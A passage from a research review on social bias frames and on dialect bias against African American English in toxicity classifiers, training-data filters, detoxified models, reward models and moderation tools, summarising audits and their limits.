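In 2022, Hartvigsen and colleagues introduced ToxiGen, one of two later datasets that changed the idea in different ways. It consists of machine-generated implicit hate about particular groups instead of posts collected from websites. The text was generated adversarially, with the goal of producing examples that classifiers get wrong. According to *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), standard toxicity classifiers did worse on this material than on explicit hate.

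Classifiers trained on generated text can do poorly on other datasets, though. In *BiasGuard*, Fan, Chen and Liu (2025) found that the classifier that comes with ToxiGen was 90.3 per cent accurate on ToxiGen but only 55.6 per cent on SBIC. They suspect that such classifiers learn the peculiarities of their own dataset.

COBRA Frames, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2023, add the social and situational context of a statement. *Adaptive Prompting* (2025) describes them as covering stereotypes and power dynamics between the speaker and the listener. The added context addresses the weakest part of the original frame, where SBIC's annotators had to guess from the text alone whether an author belonged to a group, and hardly agreed. Stating who is speaking and where removes the guesswork, but a moderation system then needs information about the speaker and the situation too.

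### Newer models on implied bias

Much of the later research on SBIC again reduces the frame to a single label, so there are more results on detecting implied bias than on explaining it. Fan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether posts from SBIC were biased, and it was right 58.0 per cent of the time. Nearly all its mistakes were false positives, posts that it flagged and the annotators had not, which made up 40.4 per cent of all posts. When the researchers added written definitions of bias and rules for judging it, accuracy rose to 80.8 per cent and false positives fell to 5.6 per cent.

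Human annotators had shown a similar effect when Röttger and colleagues gave them detailed guidelines. Much of GPT-4o's problem was evidently the lack of rules on what counts as biased. On ToxiGen, however, the same rules raised its accuracy only from 66.75 to 68.35 per cent. The SBIC results are also imprecise, since nearly all the percentages are multiples of 0.4, which suggests a sample of about 250 posts.

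Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, gave GPT-4 five labelled examples and measured an F1 of 76.0 on SBIC. Their own system, which sorts posts by the information a reader needs, scored 82.4. A small classifier handles posts whose meaning is plain. If a post hints at a hidden target, GPT-4 first writes an explanation, and a classifier then reads it together with the post. This reverses the order in GPT-2's frames, where the verdict comes before the explanation. If the context is missing, GPT-4 tries to infer it using written instructions that AI agents have refined by trial and error. Part of the system trains on the test posts, without their labels, which may raise its score.

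None of these results is directly comparable with GPT-2's 78.8 for offensiveness, because Wang and colleagues sorted posts into hate and not hate, and because GPT-2 was trained on three quarters of SBIC while GPT-4 was given only a few examples. A closer comparison is the toxicity classifier in *BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023), based on Microsoft's DeBERTa model, which reached an F1 of 87.5 on SBIC's test set. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are several generations old, and newer models may do better.

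Classifiers that score well on one dataset tend to do worse on others. In *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026), an ordinary BERT classifier trained on SBIC scored 83.7 per cent on SBIC, 59.7 on the Implicit Hate Corpus and 60.3 on a third dataset, DynaHate. A training method that also uses the implied statements raised the scores on the other two datasets to 61.8 and 62.0. The annotators' sentences therefore contain some useful information beyond the label, but using them added only about two points.

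Larger models have the same difficulty. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) reports that three models with seven or eight billion parameters, trained on the Implicit Hate Corpus, scored between 77 and 78.4 on that corpus and between 60 and 64.5 on SBIC. Some of the drop may come from the labels, because the datasets define hate differently.

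Explanations have improved since GPT-2, although a familiar error remains. *RAGing Against Misogyny* (Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues, 2026), which Sap co-wrote, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 2,344 misogynistic posts from SBIC and the Implicit Hate Corpus. The model classified 96.6 per cent of them correctly. The test did not measure false positives, because every post was misogynistic and a model that labelled everything misogynistic would have scored 100 per cent.

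Two of the researchers also rated explanations for a sample of 100 posts, from 0 for unsupported to 2 for one that clearly identified the hidden assumption, and the average was 1.345. Some explanations still followed the words of a post and missed its point. In one case, the model interpreted an insult for women as something that women wear. The insult comes from incel forums, where men blame women for their lack of partners. Giving the model a slang dictionary corrected this error, but it missed the joke in another post even though the dictionary explained the insult. Crescenzi and colleagues add that the test is easier than the word "implicit" suggests, because many of the English posts contain slurs or blunt sexual jokes.

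Implications also seem harder to write than the other parts of an explanation. In the *HateMirage* (2026) dataset, GPT-4 filled in separate fields for target, intent and implication. When two annotators rated 100 of the entries, GPT-4 did worst on the wider social implications. Human ratings like these are slow to collect, but using a language model as the rater introduces bias. Liu and Chu found in *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025) that models prefer explanations they wrote themselves.

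Recognising a stereotype does not stop a model from producing it. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) note that Claude Opus scores 99.7 per cent on BBQ, a question-answering test of social bias. They had 23 recent models write roughly 650,000 short stories, specifying one trait of the main character and letting the model choose the others. Every model produced between 20 and 45 associations that human raters considered harmful, such as giving Jewish characters jobs in finance.

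### Explanations and human moderators

When Sap and colleagues published the frames, they made a reasonable but untested claim that explanations would help moderators. Zhang and colleagues, including Sap, tested it in 2023. They asked 454 crowdworkers to act as moderators and judge 30 posts from SBIC: ten easy, ten subtly toxic, and ten that looked toxic but were harmless. Some workers saw only the post, and others also saw the targeted group. Two more sets of workers saw the post, the targeted group and an implied statement, written by the researchers for one set and by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for the other. For harmless posts, the explanation was a reason the post was harmless, for example that it used profanity without prejudice.

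With the researchers' explanations, accuracy rose by 7.2 percentage points on the subtly toxic posts and by 7.7 points on the harmless ones that looked toxic. The second gain is relevant to dialect bias because a harmless AAE tweet with a swear word is one such post. However, the experiment compared easy and hard posts rather than dialects. Naming only the group slowed workers down without improving their accuracy, so the benefit seems to come from the full sentence.

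GPT-3.5's explanations raised accuracy on the subtly toxic posts by only 2.4 points, and wrong explanations lowered it. When the model described one toxic post as harmless, 39.8 per cent of workers judged it correctly, compared with 55.4 per cent of those who had no explanation. Explanations also increased the median time per post from 10.6 seconds to about 15.

In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) had 25 professional moderators from Snapchat each judge 2,400 posts. The moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average. Structured explanations saved them 1.34 seconds, or 7.4 per cent, with no loss of accuracy, while a general statement of the rule a post broke saved no time. The structured version was preferred by 84 per cent of the moderators.

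These explanations highlighted words in the post rather than stating what it implied. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, "immigrants" was marked as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. This method doesn't work for the sentence about hiring women, because no phrase in it expresses the claim that women are less qualified. The explanations were also mostly correct, since people had written them and the researchers had deliberately made only a fifth of them wrong, half of those by presenting harmless posts as violations. The best model then available for this task had an F1 of about 53. Highlighting can therefore save professionals a little time if it is accurate, and implied statements can make crowdworkers more accurate but slower. Neither experiment tested implied statements on professional moderators.

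### Whose reading the frame records

Sap and colleagues say that they look at bias from a US perspective, and they recruited workers only in the United States and Canada. That is a sensible limit for a first dataset, but it restricts where people can use it. American annotators might well overlook a stereotype that is obvious elsewhere. In *StereoTales*, a collection of stories in ten languages by Le Jeune and colleagues, roughly half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in no more than two languages. A link between rural life and illiteracy, for example, occurred almost only in languages tied to developing countries. *StereoTales* has a similar limitation, because all 247 people who judged the harm lived in the United Kingdom.

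Annotators' politics raise a similar difficulty. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, liberal participants were more accurate than conservative ones on all three types of post. Accuracy here means agreement with the researchers' labels, so the experiment cannot show whether liberals are better at noticing bias or the labels reflect a liberal view of it. Either way, a qualification test that rewards agreement with such labels will tend to select liberal annotators. Zhang and colleagues recommend covering a broad range of political views.

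The most serious objection is that the stereotype may come from the annotator rather than the post. SBIC's form encourages this by requiring anyone who names a group to write at least two stereotypes about it, even if the post suggests only one. For the joke about the paper ball, one of the annotators' statements was that Black people don't take things seriously, which is hard to find in the text. The published agreement figures cover the fixed answers and the targeted group but not the implied statements, so they don't measure how often two annotators found the same implication in a post.

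The intent variable partly answers this objection. Annotators could mark a post as offensive but not meant to offend, and they did so for a complaint about pronouncing Korean names. But intent applies to the whole post, so the frame can't record that the author meant one stereotype and not another. The implication is easier to defend in the hiring example than in most, because the wording presupposes that hiring more women would mean lowering standards. A speaker could hardly deny making that assumption, even while denying any hostility to women.

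Other posts are more ambiguous. In one, the writer is bothered by all-female casts but never noticed the hundreds of films without any women. The annotators wrote that the post implies women aren't good actors. GPT-2 predicted no targeted group, which Sap and colleagues count as an error. But a reader could also take the post as mockery of people who complain about such casts, and in that case GPT-2's prediction is the better one.

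## Audits of later filters, reward models and moderation tools

Social Bias Frames require new annotation, which is slow and expensive. Several groups tried to reduce bias more cheaply by keeping all or most of the old labels and changing how a classifier learns from them.

### Repairing a classifier with the old labels

Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tried to make a classifier blind to dialect. In their system, an encoder *H* turns a tweet into a list of numbers. A classifier *C* uses the numbers to predict whether the tweet is abusive, and an adversary *D* uses them to predict whether it is in AAE. After ordinary training of *H* and *C*, the researchers alternate between training the adversary to recognise AAE and training the other two parts to minimise

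$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(C(H(x_i)), y_i) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(D(H(x_i)), 0.5)\right]$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is a tweet, *y<sub>i</sub>* is its label and 𝓛 measures the prediction error. The first term is small when the classifier is right. The second is smallest when the adversary's output is 0.5, no better than a coin toss, so the encoder learns to leave out whatever gives the dialect away. The constant α balances the two, and Xia and colleagues set it to 0.05.

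On the Founta dataset, the share of inoffensive AAE tweets wrongly marked "abusive" fell from 20.9 to 17.7 per cent, and overall accuracy fell by 0.9 points. On the Davidson dataset, the false positive rate for "offensive" rose from 38.3 to 42.6 per cent. Xia and colleagues point out that annotators had labelled 97 per cent of the AAE test tweets as toxic. That left only 49 tweets on which to measure false positives, so the rise amounts to about two tweets. But the rate also rose slightly, from 23.7 to 24.3 per cent, on a separate sample of 20,000 AAE tweets that the researchers assumed to be harmless. A more likely reason for the failure is that the training data contained hardly any AAE labelled inoffensive. Longer training didn't help. After six to eight rounds the classifier's accuracy dropped sharply, because much of what identifies the dialect also predicts the label.

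A year later, Zhou, Sap and colleagues at the University of Washington and Ai2 tested two other automatic approaches on the Founta dataset in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021). One trains the classifier together with a small model whose only input is the tweet's dialect probabilities. The small model captures what dialect predicts, so the classifier is less likely to learn it, and the researchers discard the small model after training. The other approach trains the classifier on a third of the data, selected with AFLite or DataMaps. AFLite drops tweets that simple models classify correctly, since surface cues probably reveal their labels. DataMaps tracks a classifier's confidence in each tweet's label during training, and one version keeps the tweets for which confidence stays low.

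| Training method | F1 | False positives on AAE (%) | Flagged, African American authors (%) | Flagged, white authors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3 | 16.8 | 12.6 | 7.2 |
| With dialect-only model | 92.3 | 16.1 | 12.6 | 7.5 |
| Random third | 92.2 | 16.7 | 13.2 | 8.3 |
| AFLite third | 91.9 | 16.8 | 11.6 | 7.3 |
| DataMaps, hard third | 92.6 | 13.7 | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Relabelled data | 91.6 | 12.7 | 10.6 | 6.9 |

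The last two columns come from tweets by survey participants who had stated their race. Of the automatic methods, training on the hard third produced the fewest AAE false positives, without lowering F1. But it slightly widened the relative racial gap. The ordinary classifier flagged tweets by African American authors 1.74 times as often as tweets by white authors, and the classifier trained on the hard third did so 1.84 times as often.

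Changing the labels worked better. Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3 rewrite AAE tweets in White-aligned English. If annotators had labelled a tweet toxic but a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless, the researchers changed the label. They relabelled 954 of the 8,260 toxic AAE tweets. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84 per cent on average. The lower F1 score may not be a loss, because the test labels contain the bias that the method removes.

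The rewriting changed more than dialect, though. GPT-3 turned "that n\*gga needs anger management" into a sentence about "that guy", so using the new label means assuming that the word doesn't matter. Zhou and colleagues offer the method as a demonstration and warn against using it in practice, partly because GPT-3 was probably trained on little AAE. Even with the new labels, the classifier flagged African American authors 1.53 times as often as white ones.

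Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, added a second classifier trained on AAE tweets. It makes the final decision when their general classifier flags a tweet that the dialect estimator identifies as AAE. They report substantially less bias and little loss of accuracy, but the second classifier still learns toxicity from the old labels. In the Davidson dataset, annotators had labelled only about 13 of the 502 AAE test tweets harmless, so Halevy and colleagues also compare how often a classifier flags each dialect. This comparison assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally toxic.

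### Filtering text before training

Developers of large language models filter billions of web pages before training. A model can't learn from pages the filter removes, so filtering errors affect every product built on the model.

Google trained its T5 model on C4, a corpus from which it had removed pages containing words on a blocklist. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), an audit led by Ai2, applied the dialect estimator to the corpus with and without this filter. The filter had removed 42 per cent of the AAE documents and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English. AAE made up 0.07 per cent of the filtered corpus.

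The blocklist explains only a small part of this scarcity, most of which arose earlier, from what web crawls collect and from other filters. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) counted AAE in 12 open corpora and put its share of C4 at 0.11 per cent even without the blocklist. AAE makes up about the same share, 0.12 per cent, of Dolma, the corpus Ai2 built for its first OLMo language models. That figure describes the finished corpus and doesn't show how much AAE Dolma's filters removed. For the main corpus behind OLMo 2, Deas and colleagues give 0.02 per cent, but the document counts printed beside this figure imply about 0.13 per cent, so the lower figure is weak evidence of a decline.

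Deas and colleagues also ran 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality on web documents in both dialects. Thirteen were more likely to remove the AAE documents. These were shorter on average (510 versus 785 by the paper's length measure), which may have affected some filters' results. Most of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of AAE conversation than AAE tweets or song lyrics, but such transcripts are rare online.

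These counts depend on an estimator that Blodgett and colleagues built for tweets, and it works badly on web pages. Three native speakers of AAE with training in linguistics read a sample of the documents it had selected from C4. They found AAE features in 44.7 per cent of the documents to which it gave a 50 to 60 per cent probability of being AAE, but in only 23 per cent of those to which it gave more than 90 per cent. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The true share of AAE is therefore probably lower than the published figures, and some of the documents counted as AAE that C4's blocklist removed were not AAE.

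Loosening the filters would also let in many bad imitations of AAE. The annotators thought that 51 per cent of the C4 texts with AAE features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some of these came from corporate social media accounts using the style for advertising.

### Detoxifying a trained model

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues, including Sap, (2021) examined what happens when developers use toxicity labels to steer a model already trained on web text. They applied four methods to GPT-2, all based on comments that annotators had labelled for toxicity. The simplest continues training the model on harmless comments only. Another generates ten continuations and keeps the one that a toxicity classifier scores lowest. A third, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it generates text. The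 fourth, GeDi, combines GPT-2's word probabilities with those of a smaller model to make words typical of toxic text less likely.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect by comparing perplexity on harmless tweets in AAE and on versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the AAE tweets. At the strongest GeDi setting they plotted, it was almost 400 times as high. Crowdworkers also compared GeDi's continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect with the original GPT-2's. They preferred GeDi's for staying on topic half as often after AAE prompts as after prompts in White-aligned English.

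Xu and colleagues attribute the result to annotators labelling too much AAE as toxic, so that a model steered away from toxicity also moves away from the dialect. That is plausible, but they did not repeat the experiment with corrected labels. The methods also learned from website comments but were tested on tweets, and AAE tweets may resemble those comments less than other tweets do. The extreme GeDi figure is weak evidence about ordinary use, because a setting that strong damages the model's output in general.

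### Perspective as labeller, filter and judge

In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, Google's scoring service. Of these, 83 tested Perspective or compared other classifiers with it, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to measure online debate, and 29 used it to filter training data. The other 18 were critiques.

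Problems arise when researchers use the same tool for several of these jobs. Suppose Perspective gives a friendly AAE greeting a high toxicity score. A filter based on that score removes the greeting from the training data, and a model trained on the remaining text is less likely to produce similar greetings. When Perspective then scores the model's output, their absence counts as an improvement. Some researchers also used Perspective's scores as labels for new classifiers, then evaluated those classifiers by how well they matched Perspective.

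Hartmann and colleagues conclude that filtering with Perspective removes AAE disproportionately. They cite Xu and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, although it steered a finished model and did not filter a corpus. Filtering probably does have this effect, but its size is uncertain because Perspective's scores correlated only weakly with AAE in ordinary tweets in 2018.

Outsiders could measure this bias by submitting texts and comparing the scores, but they could not explain it. Jigsaw had not documented who the annotators were, what instructions they followed or which texts they saw, and any of these could have caused the high scores for AAE. Jigsaw also retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test for language models, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. A lower score for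 AAE in a later year could therefore reflect a deliberate correction or a side effect of some other change.

Jigsaw is closing Perspective at the end of 2026 and offers no direct help with migration. It gives falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason for the closure. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The scores record how Perspective behaved but can't be used to test new sentences. The researchers ask Jigsaw to release the models and the annotation guidelines.

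None of the replacements discussed combines a fixed version with a clear account of what it measures. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, and its documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities. In an example from Resende that contains no swearing, Detoxify scored "I can't forget you" at 0.03 and "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.76, while a version its makers call unbiased gave 0.02 and 0.53. OpenAI's free moderation service uses a fixed set of categories, but the underlying model can change under the same name. Newer "guard" models such as Llama Guard take a written policy as input, so a website can specify that it permits swearing, but the result depends on how well the policy is written.

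Hartmann and colleagues did not test these replacements. They warn that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, so a closed competitor with fewer known faults isn't necessarily better.

### Reward models and machine-written AAE

While filters affect what text a language model is trained on, reward models affect how it answers. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), again including Sap, tested 17 reward models, three of them from Ai2. They took 1,843 examples from RewardBench, a standard test that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer, and translated them into AAE with software that applies grammar and pronunciation rules. A reward model is right if it scores the better answer higher. Some of the 17 were language models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. For these, an answer's score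 was how much more probable the training had made it.

All 17 were less accurate on the AAE versions, by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. Ai2's three models lost five, six and seven points. For example, when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, one model scored a refusal higher, but when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored the answer that gave out the PIN higher.

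Mire and colleagues then compared the scores for the two versions of each answer. All 17 models scored the AAE version lower, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. The results were mixed for 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions. Six models scored the standard version higher, nine models, including two of the three from Ai2, scored the AAE version higher, and two showed no significant difference.

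The machine-translated text may be poor AAE. In an earlier check, AAE-speaking students rated the naturalness of text from the pronunciation software at 3.01 out of 5. Low reward scores on the translated examples could therefore reflect awkward writing, which a reward model should mark down, or the dialect itself, in which case training would push the language model to avoid AAE. The human-written pairs don't settle the question either, because they are mostly tweets and the reward models had to score them as responses without prompts. The firmest conclusion is that these models handle an artificial version of AAE worse. A test with questions and answers written by AAE speakers would show how much of the problem remains with the real dialect.

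When the prompt was in AAE, every model also gave higher scores to answers in standard English than to answers in AAE. Not every user would object to this, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers found an AAE chatbot less desirable than a standard one. The loss of accuracy is the more serious finding, because a language model can process a dialect correctly without imitating it.

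*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used 17,479 real AAE tweets and had Google's Gemini rewrite them in standard English. The researchers split each tweet and its rewrite into an opening and a continuation, then measured which continuation was more probable under six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. All six assigned higher probability to the standard continuation, even after an AAE opening. Grammar had the strongest effect, especially double negatives such as "ain't nobody", whereas swearing had mattered most in the toxicity classifiers that Harris and colleagues tested. The AAE is natural and the standard version is machine-written, which reverses the problem in the reward model study. This may introduce another problem, since language models tend to assign high probability to text written by other language models.

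### Judgements about the speaker

A model can also treat AAE as ordinary text and still associate negative traits with its speakers. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues compared language models' associations with speakers of AAE and of standard English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reports that the models' associations with African Americans were comparatively positive when a prompt named their race, but negative when only the dialect implied it. The gap was especially wide in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The bias extended to judgements about speakers' employability and criminality.

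This result suggests that training against open racism can leave a prejudice against dialect in place. It also shows why a reward model's score is an incomplete test of that prejudice. The 2,019 pairs of tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used also make up most of the human-written pairs in the study by Mire and colleagues. The reward models did not consistently score the AAE tweets lower, but a model may give a sentence an acceptable score and still associate its author with a worse job.

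Haq and Saldías tested two newer open models on a different question, comparing users who state their race with users who only write in a dialect. The models refused requests in dialect less often than requests from users who said they were Black, and sanitised their answers less. However, only the instruction was in dialect, and the researchers had refined its wording with a language model's help. The AAE version begins "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", which few people would type to an assistant. The experiment shows that style can affect refusals, but doesn't establish whether the prejudice found in 2024 persists in newer models.

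### Harmless text flagged and harmful text missed

Most research since 2019 has examined whether tools flag harmless AAE. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) also examined whether tools miss harmful AAE. They tested filters that can block a user's prompt before an image generator draws anything. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to translate 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts into AAE and four other varieties of English.

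| Filter | Prompts flagged (%) | Standard English | AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | harmless | 15.6 | 32.4 |
| | harmful | 71.6 | 88.1 |
| LatentGuard | harmless | 3.8 | 8.1 |
| | harmful | 37.3 | 52.4 |
| OpenAI moderation | harmful | 30.0 | 26.9 |

The open-source filter NSFW-T flagged twice as many harmless prompts in AAE as in standard English. One of the flagged AAE prompts described an unmade bed with a laptop on it. OpenAI's service flagged almost no harmless prompts in standard English. It caught three percentage points fewer of the harmful prompts in AAE than in standard English, a small drop compared with the 70 per cent it missed in standard English.

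Kim and colleagues also count LatentGuard's higher flagging rate on harmful AAE prompts as over-flagging, but flagging harmful prompts is correct. Only the increase among harmless prompts, which is smaller, is an error. LatentGuard and NSFW-T seem to give AAE higher scores whatever its content, so they catch more harmful prompts and wrongly flag more harmless ones.

Kim and colleagues added random typing errors to the standard prompts to check that the filters were not just reacting to unfamiliar text. They added enough errors to make the prompts differ from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, and found that dialect had an effect beyond that of the errors. The reward model study had no such control. Kim and colleagues' dialect prompts were still machine-written, and the translated prompt about a bed, with its "da window" and "plain lil' bedroom", reads like a caricature.

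In the most encouraging result, Kim and colleagues retrained the NSFW-T type of filter on equal amounts of all six varieties, and the gap disappeared. Each translated prompt kept the label of its original, so annotators' opinions of AAE could not affect the label. The Twitter datasets lack this safeguard, which may explain why adjusting the training had achieved so little there. However, the filter was retrained and tested on the same kind of machine-written dialect, so it may do less well with real users.

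A smaller audit suggests that older open classifiers still have the original dialect bias. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran toxic-bert, which was also trained on Jigsaw's data, on 10,000 tweets in each dialect. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard English. As in several earlier studies, nobody had labelled the tweets, so some of the gap may reflect real differences in content. The audit also covered only one model and was done by one independent researcher.

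### Direct influence and citation

The 2019 study shaped some of this work directly. Xia and colleagues reused its classifier design and data split, and thanked Sap and Card for their help. Zhou and colleagues took the idea of relabelling from its priming experiment. Halevy and colleagues hoped that a model trained on AAE would label text as an annotator who knows the dialect would. Sap also co-wrote the debiasing test, the GPT-2 experiment, the C4 audit and the reward model study. Much of the direct influence therefore consists of one researcher and his colleagues pursuing the same question.

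Kim and colleagues and Ghimire cite the study as background, as do Sabadin, Harding and Kingston in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). The last three, two of whom work for the vendor Tuteliq, argue that moderation tools both flag harmless text and miss harmful text because they judge the wording of a message instead of what it does. Their experiment compares five open systems across eleven languages but does not test AAE, so it can't confirm the argument for dialect. It does show a risk in relying on false positive rates, as most of the repair studies did. A system that works poorly in a language may flag very little in it, harmful or not, and that language can then look the most fairly treated if only false positives are counted.
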